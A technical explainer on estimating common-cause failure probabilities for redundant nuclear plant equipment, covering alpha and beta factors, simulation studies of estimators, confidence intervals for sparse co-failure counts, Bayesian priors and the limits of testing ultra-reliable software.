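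Stott and colleagues report that NASA's Constellation programme left the choice of formula to its project teams. The teams all used alpha factors from nuclear plants, but each picked the formula that matched how it planned to test its hardware. Designs with staggered tests then appeared safer because of the formula alone. Stott and colleagues accept that staggering may bring real benefits, for instance because different operators carry out the tests, but the parameter does not measure them. They recommend using the non-staggered formula throughout. Krcal and Bäckström warn of a related error with software that models each test over time. Such software already accounts for the shorter life of a shared fault, so an analyst who also enters the staggered formula counts the reduction twice.

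### Kelly and Hemphill's simulation

Nobody knows a real plant's true probability of joint failure, so analysts cannot use real plants to check an estimator's accuracy. Kelly and Hemphill therefore applied fourteen variants of the methods to their artificial records: the beta factor, eight versions of the binomial model, and basic parameter and multiple Greek letter estimators with and without Bayesian adjustments.

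Kelly and Hemphill's first simulation followed the binomial model, with groups of three, five and nine components and records of 10,000 to 1,000,000 hours. Shocks arrived once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours on average and disabled each component with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Some runs also included a lethal shock about every 100,000 hours. They generated 1,000 records for each combination. In one example with three components, 762 of the 1,000 records contained no co-failure from an ordinary shock, and they used only the other 238. Leaving out records without such co-failures tends to raise the average estimate for every method, so part of the overestimation they report comes from this selection.

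The second simulation broke the binomial pattern by adding failures of two, three and all five components. The third pooled data from three dissimilar plants and used the pooled data to estimate each plant's probabilities separately. In one version the plants differed in how often shocks occurred, and in another they also differed in how likely a shock was to make a component fail.

The table shows the average estimate divided by the true probability that all five components fail. A value of 1 would be perfect.

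| Method | Binomial pattern, weak shocks, none lethal | Extra failures of 2, 3 and 5 | Three dissimilar plants, estimate for the safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 3,500–6,500 | 41 | 700 |
| Binomial, lethal shocks not separated | 8 (longest records only) | 0.2 | 140 |
| Binomial, lethal shocks and shared single failures identified | 2–21 | under 2 | 130 |
| Basic parameter | 0–2 | about 1 | 240 |

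The beta method errs because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. In the first column, most co-failures involved two of the five components, but the method counted them all as failures of all five. The true probability of losing all five was 2.4 in 100 million per day of operation. In groups of nine, where some of the true probabilities were near one in a trillion, the estimates were up to about 100 million times too high. For groups of three the method was usually tolerable, although in one sparse case its estimates were still 19 to 80 times too high.

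The binomial model's error was more dangerous because it was an underestimate. In the second simulation, the version that did not separate lethal shocks put the probability of losing all five components at a fifth of its true value, because it fitted a single value of f to the many double failures. In the first simulation, two versions that ignored lethal shocks underestimated the same probability by at least a factor of ten. When Kelly and Hemphill pooled plants with different values of f, every version gave a result about five times too low for the plant where shocks were most likely to disable each component. A factor of five is small compared with the beta method's errors, but an underestimate can lead an operator to believe that a weak system is safe, whereas an overestimate leads to spending on unnecessary equipment.

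The basic parameter method had the smallest biases overall, but bias describes the average estimate, not a typical one. For the loss of all five components in the first column, most estimates were zero and a few were far too high, with a standard deviation 9 to 45 times the mean.

No method worked well when the plants were dissimilar and the plant of interest had contributed the least data. Pooling gives roughly the average across plants, and the safest plant's true rate of complete failure was hundreds of times lower. Kelly and Hemphill add that analysts in practice leave out plants with no co-failures, which raises pooled estimates further. They concluded that the industry's overwhelming problem was its lack of reliable data, and that better estimators would not make up for it.

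### When the record contains no co-failure

All the estimators above except the Bayesian variants use maximum likelihood, which means they pick the parameter value that makes the observed record most probable. Suppose co-failures occur at a constant rate r and a group runs for time T without one. The probability of this record is e^(−rT), which is highest when r is zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate is zero no matter how short the record is.

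The international data suggest that a group of diesel generators has a complete co-failure about once in 200 group-years. An operator with 50 group-years of records would then have a 78 per cent chance of having seen none, and would estimate the rate as zero. An operator who had seen one would estimate one in 50 group-years, four times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many operators, but no single operator with a record of that length could get close to it.

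A zero estimate is especially harmful in a risk model because it amounts to assuming that components fail independently. With β = 0 and p = 0.01, each additional component appears to make the system a hundred times safer. The only evidence for independence is a record too short to reveal dependence.

The binomial model can give a positive probability for a complete failure that has never happened, as long as the record contains smaller co-failures. But if every co-failure involved exactly two components, its formula sets f to zero, which would mean that shocks never cause components to fail, even though the record contains such failures. This happened in 83 of the 238 usable records in the sparse example above.

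For larger groups, Kelly and Hemphill suggest a partial solution: estimating the probability that K or more components fail instead of exactly K. If a system of five pumps needs three to work, it fails when any three, four or five are lost, so the analyst can count all these events together. A record with no failures of exactly four pumps may still contain some of three. This method does not help with a pair, or with any record that has no co-failures of the relevant size. In those cases, an analyst can calculate the highest plausible rate given an empty record, or add outside information through a prior distribution, although the simple priors in the simulation often made the estimates far too high.

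## How many failures a meaningful estimate needs

When a record holds only a few co-failures, chance alone can make an estimate several times too high or too low. Analysts express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated percentage of records, usually 95%. That percentage is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

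### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a record of 20 failure events in pairs of pumps includes one double failure, so the observed α₂ is 5 per cent. The usual textbook shortcut adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range from −4.6 to 14.6 per cent. A negative share is impossible, and the upper limit is much too low.

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works directly from the binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true share s at which a record of 20 events would contain one co-failure or none only 2.5 per cent of the time:

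(1 − s)²⁰ + 20s(1 − s)¹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is 24.9 per cent. The lower limit is the share at which such a record would contain one or more co-failures only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − (1 − s)²⁰ = 0.025

This gives 0.13 per cent. Longer records with the same observed share give narrower intervals:

| Co-failures | Failure events | 95% interval for the share | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
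| 1 | 20 | 0.13% to 24.9% | about 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.6% to 16.9% | 28 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 7 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 1.8 |

For pairs tested at the same time, the first row corresponds to a β between 0.0025 and 0.40. At the low end, if each pump fails once in 100 demands, shared causes would produce fewer double failures than coincidence. At the high end, adding a second pump would reduce the probability of losing all pumping by a factor of less than 2.5. An engineer with this record therefore can't tell whether a second pump would make the system much more reliable.

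The interval's width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of co-failures. Five co-failures in 100 events give limits of about 0.33 and 2.3 times the estimate. Five in 10,000 events give nearly the same ratios, although the estimate is a hundred times lower. A long record with few co-failures therefore shows that the share is small but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

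When co-failures are a small share of all failures, the margin of error on that share, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 1.96/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of co-failures. A margin of 50 per cent requires about 15 co-failures ((1.96/0.5)²), and a margin of 20 per cent requires about 96. Halving the margin takes four times as many co-failures. The formula is approximate for small counts. With 15 co-failures, the exact limits are 44 per cent below the estimate and 65 per cent above it.

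If the true share of co-failures is 5 per cent, observing 15 of them takes about 300 failure events. At the 1.75 per cent calculated earlier for pairs in US reactors, it takes about 860. Complete co-failures of diesel generators occur about once in 200 group-years, so observing 15 takes about 3,000 group-years. No single operator could estimate this rate from its own experience as precisely as the international exchange can from its records. The exchange has recorded 36 complete co-failures, which put the rate between one in 146 and one in 288 group-years if the events are independent.

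Some decisions need less precision. Five co-failures can distinguish a β of 0.005 from a β of 0.1, which may be enough to decide whether a third component is worth buying.

### When the record contains no co-failures

An empty record gives an estimate of zero, but it also sets an upper limit. If the true share is s, the chance that n failure events include no co-failure is (1 − s)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below s, an analyst needs enough failures to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

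n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

For small s this is close to 3/s, which statisticians call the rule of three. The whole 5 per cent goes into the upper limit here because a lower one cannot be estimated from an empty record.

| Share to rule out | Failures needed if none is a co-failure | Failures needed if one is | Demands for the second column, at one failure per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
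| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2,995,000 |

The second column counts failures, not demands, because a successful start is no evidence of whether a pump's failures tend to be shared. If plants test each pump once a month and it fails once in 1,000 tests, 299 failures take about 25,000 pump-years, or about 250 years for a fleet of 100 pumps.

β matters more when components are more reliable, but reliable components fail less often, so evidence about β accumulates more slowly. If engineers make a pump ten times as reliable, they need ten times as many demands to learn the same amount about how its failures are shared. Claims of a very small β quickly become impossible to support. Ten AI safeguards would perform nearly independently if β were one in a billion, but confirming that value would take about three billion failures.

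The same rule works for rates. If a group runs for time T without a co-failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. The operator with 50 group-years of diesel generator records and no complete co-failure can therefore rule out only rates above one in 17 group-years, a limit twelve times the international average.

### Clustered and unlike events

These figures assume that failure events are independent and that each has the same chance of being shared. Failure records seldom meet either condition.

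Suppose that four of the five co-failures in a record of 100 events happened at one plant, where a bad batch of fuel filters repeatedly disabled pairs of generators before staff traced the cause. Those four co-failures had one cause, so the record contains only two occurrences of a shared cause. Limits based on two events run from an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it, compared with a third to 2.3 times for five events.

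Milder clustering also matters. If a record consists of clusters of m events each, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two events in the same cluster, the effective number of events is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If ten plants each contribute ten events and the correlation r is only 0.1, the effective number of events is 53 rather than 100. The interval for an observed share of 5 per cent then widens from 1.6–11 per cent to about 0.9–15 per cent. Analysts rarely know r, so they usually cannot calculate how much to widen the interval.

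Combining unlike equipment causes a different error. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives an α₂ of 0.011 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, it gives 0.153 for blockages caused by extreme conditions, such as a surge of debris. An average of the two would not describe either kind of equipment. Its confidence interval could still be narrow, because the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the error of treating two populations as one.

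Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) found in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that 53 of the 164 co-failures in the US database from 2006 to 2020 involved settings that were out of tolerance, such as a relief valve that would open at slightly the wrong pressure. The equipment in these cases may still have done its job. The published component estimates leave them out, although general counts of co-failures include them.

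Another 21 co-failures came from extreme environmental stress. Wishart and colleagues argue that these should also be removed because they are not random failures. In their view, the same event that blocks the screens can force the reactor to shut down, so risk analysts should model the blockage as a consequence of that event. If the two categories do not overlap, only 90 of the 164 co-failures would remain. The 21 would still need a place elsewhere in the risk model, since such events are among the most likely ways to lose redundant equipment.

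Even when the recorded events are similar, the counts behind an estimate can be much smaller than the number of events. Ma and Kvarfordt's figure for pumps that fail to start draws on four co-failures and 339.9 independent failures. Weighting for doubtful evidence and converting to pairs reduce these to about 1.35 double failures and 145 single ones. The exact method, applied to these fractional counts, gives a 95 per cent interval for α₂ of roughly 0.05 to 4 per cent. Ma and Kvarfordt's published 90 per cent interval, which also uses a prior distribution, is 0.17 to 2.6 per cent.

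The uncertainty grows with the size of the group. For all seven pumps in a group failing to start, the same data give a median α₇ of about one in a million and a 95th percentile about 700 times higher. Analysts call this ratio the error factor. Wishart and colleagues suggest treating any parameter with an error factor above 20 as undetermined. In the dataset that divides US estimates by cause, about a quarter of the entries have error factors above 20, and 5 per cent have error factors above 10,000.

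Counting failures that could not have been shared also makes the sample look larger than it is. The first version of Ma and Kvarfordt's report counted 60.1 independent failures to start, and no co-failures, among steam-driven pumps that supply emergency feedwater. Most of the plants had only one such pump, so a co-failure there was impossible. If all 60 failures could have been shared, the absence of co-failures would put α₂ below about 5 per cent. When Ma and Kvarfordt restricted the data to the five reactors with at least two of these pumps, no failures to start remained, and the estimate of α₂ rose from 0.0057 to the prior value of 0.0205.

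### The decline in US co-failures

Fewer US co-failures now occur each year, which is good for safety but makes the parameter harder to estimate. The counts below come from Ma and Kvarfordt. The last column shows the results of applying the exact method to complete co-failures, assuming a constant rate within each period.

| Period | All co-failures | Per year | Complete co-failures | 95% interval for complete co-failures per year |
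|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 2.9 to 6.9 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 1.5 to 4.7 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.06 to 1.8 |

(The total for 1997–2001 happens to equal the total for 2006–2020 that Wishart and colleagues examined.)

The last period covers four years instead of five, but the annual rate still fell tenfold. This fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If complete co-failures had continued at five a year, the probability of seeing two or fewer in 2017–2020 would have been less than one in a million. The most recent drop is much less certain, because at the 2012–2016 rate of one a year, two or fewer in four years would happen about a quarter of the time.

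Better maintenance, fewer operating reactors or changes in reporting could each have caused the decline, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. A fall in co-failures also does not necessarily mean a fall in β, because independent failures may have become rarer too. However, the share of failures that are co-failures does appear to have dropped. Ma and Kvarfordt report that the mean α₂ in the laboratory's general prior for pairs was 0.041 when derived from 1991–2005 data and 0.021 when derived from 1997–2015 data. The estimate roughly halved even though the two periods overlap by nine years.

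Analysts have responded to the trend by repeatedly discarding older data. The first US estimates covered 1980–1995. The 2003 update started from 1985, the 2005 update from 1991 and the 2009 update from 1997, each time to leave out earlier years with many more co-failures. The 2020 update used a 15-year window starting in 2006. Even this window averages 10.9 co-failures a year, more than three times the rate in its last four years.

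A shorter window would reflect current equipment better but leave almost no co-failures to count. The 2017–2020 data contain two complete co-failures across all component types in all US reactors. Ma and Kvarfordt dropped many system-specific estimates from the 2020 update because the 15-year window contained no co-failures and at most one independent failure for each. An analyst could instead fit a declining trend to the whole record, which would use the old data without treating them as current. That requires assuming a shape for the decline, and the recent counts are too small to check that assumption well.

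In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues call the falling number of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and say a new method may be necessary. In July 2026, they still described the next update, based on 2011–2025 data, as planned for that year.

The new window will probably hold far fewer events. If 2011 was a typical year for its period and co-failures have continued since 2020 at the 2017–2020 rate, it will contain about 89 co-failures, of which about 12 were complete. Twelve events give a margin of error of nearly 60 per cent, and dividing them by component, system or cause would widen it. There is still a reason to divide them, because the causes differ. For pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an overall α₂ of 0.011, but 0.015 for design faults, 0.019 for human error and 0.035 for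 environmental causes. The overall figure rests on only four co-failures, which are too few to reveal much about any one cause.

### Testing and very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot make up for sparse operating experience when a system must almost never fail. Both concern software, whose faults are design mistakes. Copies of a program share the same mistakes, so running a spare copy does not protect against them.

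Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that must fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The expected time until the first failure in a test is then:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
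| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still be weak evidence. By the same rule of three, a test without failures would have to run about three times as long to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

The requirement is this strict because even very low failure rates add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a calculation that a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds its own risk.

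One possible shortcut is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to results from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight-control requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach this level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

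Repairs bring diminishing returns because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was about 70. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures.

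Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one. These need much less test time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time to the first failure is 1.3 years, and at one input a month it is 16 days. The exception does not cover flight control, which must respond many times a second. Even for slower systems these times are optimistic, because programs that run less often usually take longer to process each input, and checking every answer adds more time.

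The part of their argument that matters most for common-mode failure concerns redundant software. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, the versions vote, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, the probability of system failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input a second. Under these assumptions, engineers could estimate each version's failure rate with a feasible amount of testing and use those estimates to calculate the system's failure rate.

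Unless we assume the versions fail independently, the same three failure rates can produce an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. To narrow that range, engineers need the probability that each pair of versions fails together. Each of these probabilities must be at least as small as the failure probability they want to prove for the whole system, so measuring them takes as much testing as measuring the system itself, even if redundancy makes the system safer.

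Extrapolating from a test with no joint failures is dangerous for the same reason. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

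The zero-event rule explains why such a long test provides so little information. In 100 years the three versions would fail only about 26 times in total, and roughly one failure event in 300 is shared. Observing 26 failures without a co-failure rules out only shared fractions above about 11 per cent, which is far higher than one in 300.

Butler and Finelli argue that a general model of joint failures could replace direct measurement only if engineers showed that it held for extremely reliable software, which would mean testing many sets of programs for over 100,000 years each. Experiments on less reliable software can disprove independence. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. But no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the failure rates that flight control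 requires.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. Suppose a program has run for time t₀ without failing, and the observer began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before concluding that the program has an even chance of running for a billion more.

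A more confident starting belief could reduce the test time needed, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test began, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

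Past success with similar products does not give enough confidence either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no view of its success rate, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92 per cent, so the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, even assuming that it is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a few past projects in which redundant versions seldom failed together cannot make an engineer almost certain that the next project will go as well.

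Certification standards have dealt with this problem in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the guidance for airliner software in effect required a very low failure probability, but accepted evidence of good practice instead of proof because nobody could provide the proof. UK nuclear guidance of the time ruled out assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. That limit is much easier to test, since about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support it. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

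*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective on their earlier paper, describes opposite reactions to its argument. Some critics reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Other readers took the paper as a defence of the existing certification rules, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither view. They argue that a probabilistic analysis is useful precisely when it shows how little confidence the evidence supports, because regulators can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

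They also deny having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, although many writers have credited them with one. What engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Cheap computing has since moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers would detect a wrong one. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the tests could not have revealed a serious fault, running a billion more of them will not reduce that chance.

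*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) quantifies this kind of doubt. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, as their certification claims, but the other 10 per cent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of up to about 0.1 × 10⁻², or one in a thousand, and the claimed 10⁻⁷ contributes almost nothing to that figure.

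Safe operation can reduce the doubt. In this example, a model with the higher accident probability would be very unlikely to complete 1,000 flights safely, so after 1,000 safe flights the risk falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the bad models instead had an accident probability of 10⁻⁵, the passenger's initial risk would be only about one in a million, but 1,000 safe flights would hardly change it. Strigini therefore sees value in a backup argument for a weaker limit that would probably hold even if the main claim were wrong.

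The same calculation applies to β. If an engineer is 90 per cent sure that β is 0.001 but thinks it could otherwise be 0.1, the expected value is about 0.011. The probability of a shared failure is then about eleven times what it would be if β were 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the engineer's preferred estimate is wrong.

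## Filling gaps with pooled data and prior distributions

When a plant's own record is too short to give a usable estimate, analysts pool data from many plants into a starting estimate, then adjust it up or down using the plant's own failure record. This method is called Bayesian updating. The spread of plausible values before the plant's data are added is the prior distribution, and the spread afterwards is the posterior distribution.

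### Updating an estimate for pairs

For a group of two, analysts usually describe what they believe about α₂ with a Beta distribution. It covers the values from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The density at a share s is proportional to s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1), and the mean is a/(a + b). A record of n failure events with k co-failures has a probability proportional to s^k × (1 − s)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the posterior is another Beta distribution:

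Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an imaginary record of a co-failures and b single failures, to which the analyst adds the real ones.

Ma and colleagues reproduce a prior for pairs of components in US reactors, Beta(0.473, 26.61), which comes from the 1995–2005 counts used earlier. Its mean is 0.0175, and it carries the weight of about 27 failure events, of which less than half an event is a co-failure. The distribution is very wide, with 90 per cent of its probability between about 0.00005 and 0.07. Suppose a plant with this prior then records 30 failure events in its own pairs of pumps:

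| Co-failures among the 30 | Observed share | Posterior mean of α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.043 |

With no co-failure, the estimate falls by half but stays above zero, so the risk model does not treat the pumps as independent merely because the record is short. With one co-failure, the estimate is three times as high as with none. This ratio is the same for a record of any length, because changing a single failure into a double one raises the numerator from 0.473 to 1.473. A second co-failure raises the estimate by a further 68 per cent, and a third by 40 per cent. The prior prevents a zero estimate, but the result still depends heavily on whether an analyst classifies one doubtful event as shared.

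The estimate changes so easily because analysts deliberately make the prior weak. The pooled record contains 2,167 failure events. If those events counted in full, the prior would be Beta(37.9, 2,129.4), and the plant's 30 events would hardly affect the estimate, which would be 0.0172 with no co-failure and 0.0177 with one. Giving the pooled events full weight would be reasonable only if all the equipment in the pool shared one value of α₂. Analysts instead use a constrained noninformative prior, which keeps the industry's mean but is as uncertain as possible around it. This cuts the weight of the pooled record to about an eightieth.

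### Several alpha factors at once

A group of three has three alpha factors, which must add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to such sets. It has one parameter for each alpha factor, and updating adds n₁, n₂ and n₃ to the corresponding parameters. The mean of each alpha factor is its parameter divided by the sum of the three parameters.

Ma and colleagues derived a newer set of priors from 1997–2015 data. For groups of three, the prior's parameters are 57.98, 0.851 and 0.277, so α₂ has a mean of 0.0144 and α₃ a mean of 0.0047. If a plant records 29 single failures and one double failure, the parameters become 86.98, 1.851 and 0.277. The mean of α₂ rises to 0.0208, and the mean of α₃ falls to 0.0031.

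The mean of α₃ would also have fallen to 0.0031 if all 30 failures had been single. In a Dirichlet model, a double failure is no more relevant to triple failures than a single failure is. Few engineers would agree, since a cause that has disabled two pumps out of three is a reason to worry about the third. The binomial failure rate model does link double failures to triple failures, but it leads to the underestimates that Kelly and Hemphill found.

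With priors for larger groups, ordinary failures also change the estimates less and rare failures change them more. The 1997–2015 prior has the weight of 23 failure events for pairs, 59 for groups of three and 396 for groups of eight. The prior for groups of eight includes only 0.095 of a complete failure, so the first observed one would multiply the estimate of α₈ by more than eleven.

### Steam-driven pumps with no record

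Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply a reactor's steam generators when the main feedwater system stops. In August 2022, Ma and Kvarfordt had to correct their estimate for the steam-driven pumps because most plants have only one. The corrected data covered five reactors (Calvert Cliffs 1 and 2, Davis-Besse, and Turkey Point 3 and 4) and included no failures to start, so the estimate of α₂ equaled the prior's mean.

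The Beta formula shows where both the old and the new figures came from. The 1997–2015 prior for pairs is Beta(0.469, 22.4). With no co-failures in the record, the estimate is 0.469 divided by 22.9 plus the number of independent failures. The same calculation reproduces every estimate that Ma and Kvarfordt published for steam-driven pumps that fail to start:

| Pumps | Independent failures | Co-failures | α₂ |
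|---|---|---|---|
| All steam-driven pumps (withdrawn) | 145.1 | 0 | 0.0028 |
| High-pressure injection and core cooling | 64.0 | 0 | 0.0054 |
| Auxiliary feedwater, before the correction | 60.1 | 0 | 0.0057 |
| Main feedwater | 5.0 | 0 | 0.0168 |
| Auxiliary feedwater, after the correction | 0 | 0 | 0.0205 |

The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest, yet none of the records contains a co-failure. The estimates differ only because some records contain more single failures than others. Auxiliary feedwater pumps have the highest estimate because their record contains the fewest single failures, so the estimate is not evidence that they are especially prone to shared failures. For the failure to keep running, one independent failure remained after the correction, and it lowered the estimate only from 0.0205 to 0.0196.

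Ma and Kvarfordt say that analysts could instead use the estimate for the high-pressure injection and core cooling pumps, or one that covers many types of equipment. Switching to the high-pressure pumps would cut α₂ for a failure to start by almost three-quarters. Whether those pumps are similar enough is an engineering question that cannot be settled from the counts. Ma and Kvarfordt generally advise using the most specific record that has sufficient data, then the industry-wide record for that type of component, and the prior alone or a general estimate only if neither fits. They let users decide how much data is sufficient.

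### Converting events to another group size

Redundant groups vary in size between plants, so an analyst who pools plant records must convert each event to the group size of interest. Converting to a smaller group, called mapping down, is mostly counting, as in the earlier example of two failed generators in a group of four.

Mapping up is harder because the analyst must guess what would have happened to components that did not exist. If a plant had two pumps and both failed, the record cannot show whether a third and a fourth would have failed too. The US method assumes, as the binomial model does, that the shared cause would have made each extra pump fail with the same probability, ρ, independently of the others. One double failure then counts as ρ of a triple failure in a group of three and ρ² of a quadruple failure in a group of four.

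The result depends heavily on ρ. A double failure adds 0.72 to the count of quadruple failures if ρ is 0.85, 0.25 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.04 if ρ is 0.2. US analysts originally allowed values up to 0.85, but in their 2003 update they judged this very conservative and adopted 0.5.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual gives a formula for estimating ρ from an event's impact vector in a group of m components:

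ρ = (2F₂ + 6F₃ + … + m(m − 1)Fₘ) / ((m − 1) × (F₁ + 2F₂ + … + mFₘ))

When both components of a pair have certainly failed, this is 2/2, or 1, whatever the cause. The upper limit on ρ then determines the answer. Ma and colleagues explain that a better formula would not help, because every co-failure in a pair involves exactly two components and so provides no information about ρ. Groups of three or more do provide it, but using their value for pairs assumes that shared causes spread the same way in both.

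Mapping up can also leave inferred events outnumbering observed ones. The 1997–2015 data contain 56 complete co-failures: 34 in pairs, 12 in groups of three and 10 in larger groups. With ρ at 0.5, mapping would add 17 triple failures from the pairs and 10 from the larger groups, so 27 of the 39 triple failures in the converted record would be inferred.

To avoid this, analysts map only the partial co-failures and take the complete ones from the smooth curve described earlier, but the curve introduces its own errors. For groups of four, it gives 10.8 complete failures, while the plants recorded two. Using the observed two would lower the prior mean of α₄ from 0.0025 to 0.0010. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the curve that earlier analysts had fitted, so they used a different formula. When they applied it to environmental causes alone, it gave negative probabilities for large groups,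 and they adjusted the curve by hand.

They also found mistakes in the official table of mapping formulas, which had been in use for decades. If both pumps in a pair fail, an analyst who takes ρ to be 0.5 might want the expected number of double failures in a group of four. The table gives 0.25, the probability that neither extra pump fails. But one of the six possible pairs in a group of four consists of the two extra pumps, and a plant with only two pumps could never have recorded that pair's failure. Including it raises the figure by a fifth, to 0.30. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in ρ.

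### Whether the pooled equipment is alike

A prior is useful only if the equipment in the pool resembles the equipment being assessed. One check is to compare successive editions of the US prior, which should agree if the pool is stable. The last two columns show the posterior mean after the same 30 failure events.

| Years of data | Prior for pairs | Prior mean of α₂ | After 30 events, no co-failure | After 30 events, one co-failure |
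|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | Beta(0.470, 9.53) | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| 1985–2003 | Beta(0.451, 14.1) | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 1991–2005 | Beta(0.435, 10.2) | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| 1991–2007 | Beta(0.460, 17.4) | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 1995–2005 | Beta(0.473, 26.6) | 0.0175 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 1997–2015 | Beta(0.469, 22.4) | 0.0205 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The mean fell from 0.047 to 0.0175, though not steadily. Co-failures became rarer over these years, which explains part of the fall. But the means of the third and fourth priors differ by more than a third, even though their data differ by only two years. Two extra years could hardly change a 15-year average that much, so the analysts' methods or the coding of events probably changed as well. This is hard to check because the analysts never published the details of how they built the early priors.

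The choice of edition matters much less once a plant has some data. The highest prior mean is 2.7 times the lowest, but after 30 failure events that ratio falls to 1.4, while a single co-failure still changes the estimate by a factor of three. Having more data also reduces the effect of a mistake that Ma and colleagues found. From 2007 to the 2015 update, the published reports printed the prior with a mean of 0.026, but the software that calculated the estimates still used the older one with a mean of 0.041. The resulting error was between about 10 and 16 per cent for equipment with 30 failures and nearly 60 per cent for equipment with almost none.

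Another check is to divide the pool by equipment type. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) counted 269 co-failures from 1997–2015: 123 in valves, 51 in strainers, 47 in pumps, 15 in generators and 33 in other equipment. A generic prior applied to pumps is therefore based on a pool in which almost half the co-failures are from valves and nearly a fifth are from strainers, which clog in ways that pumps do not.

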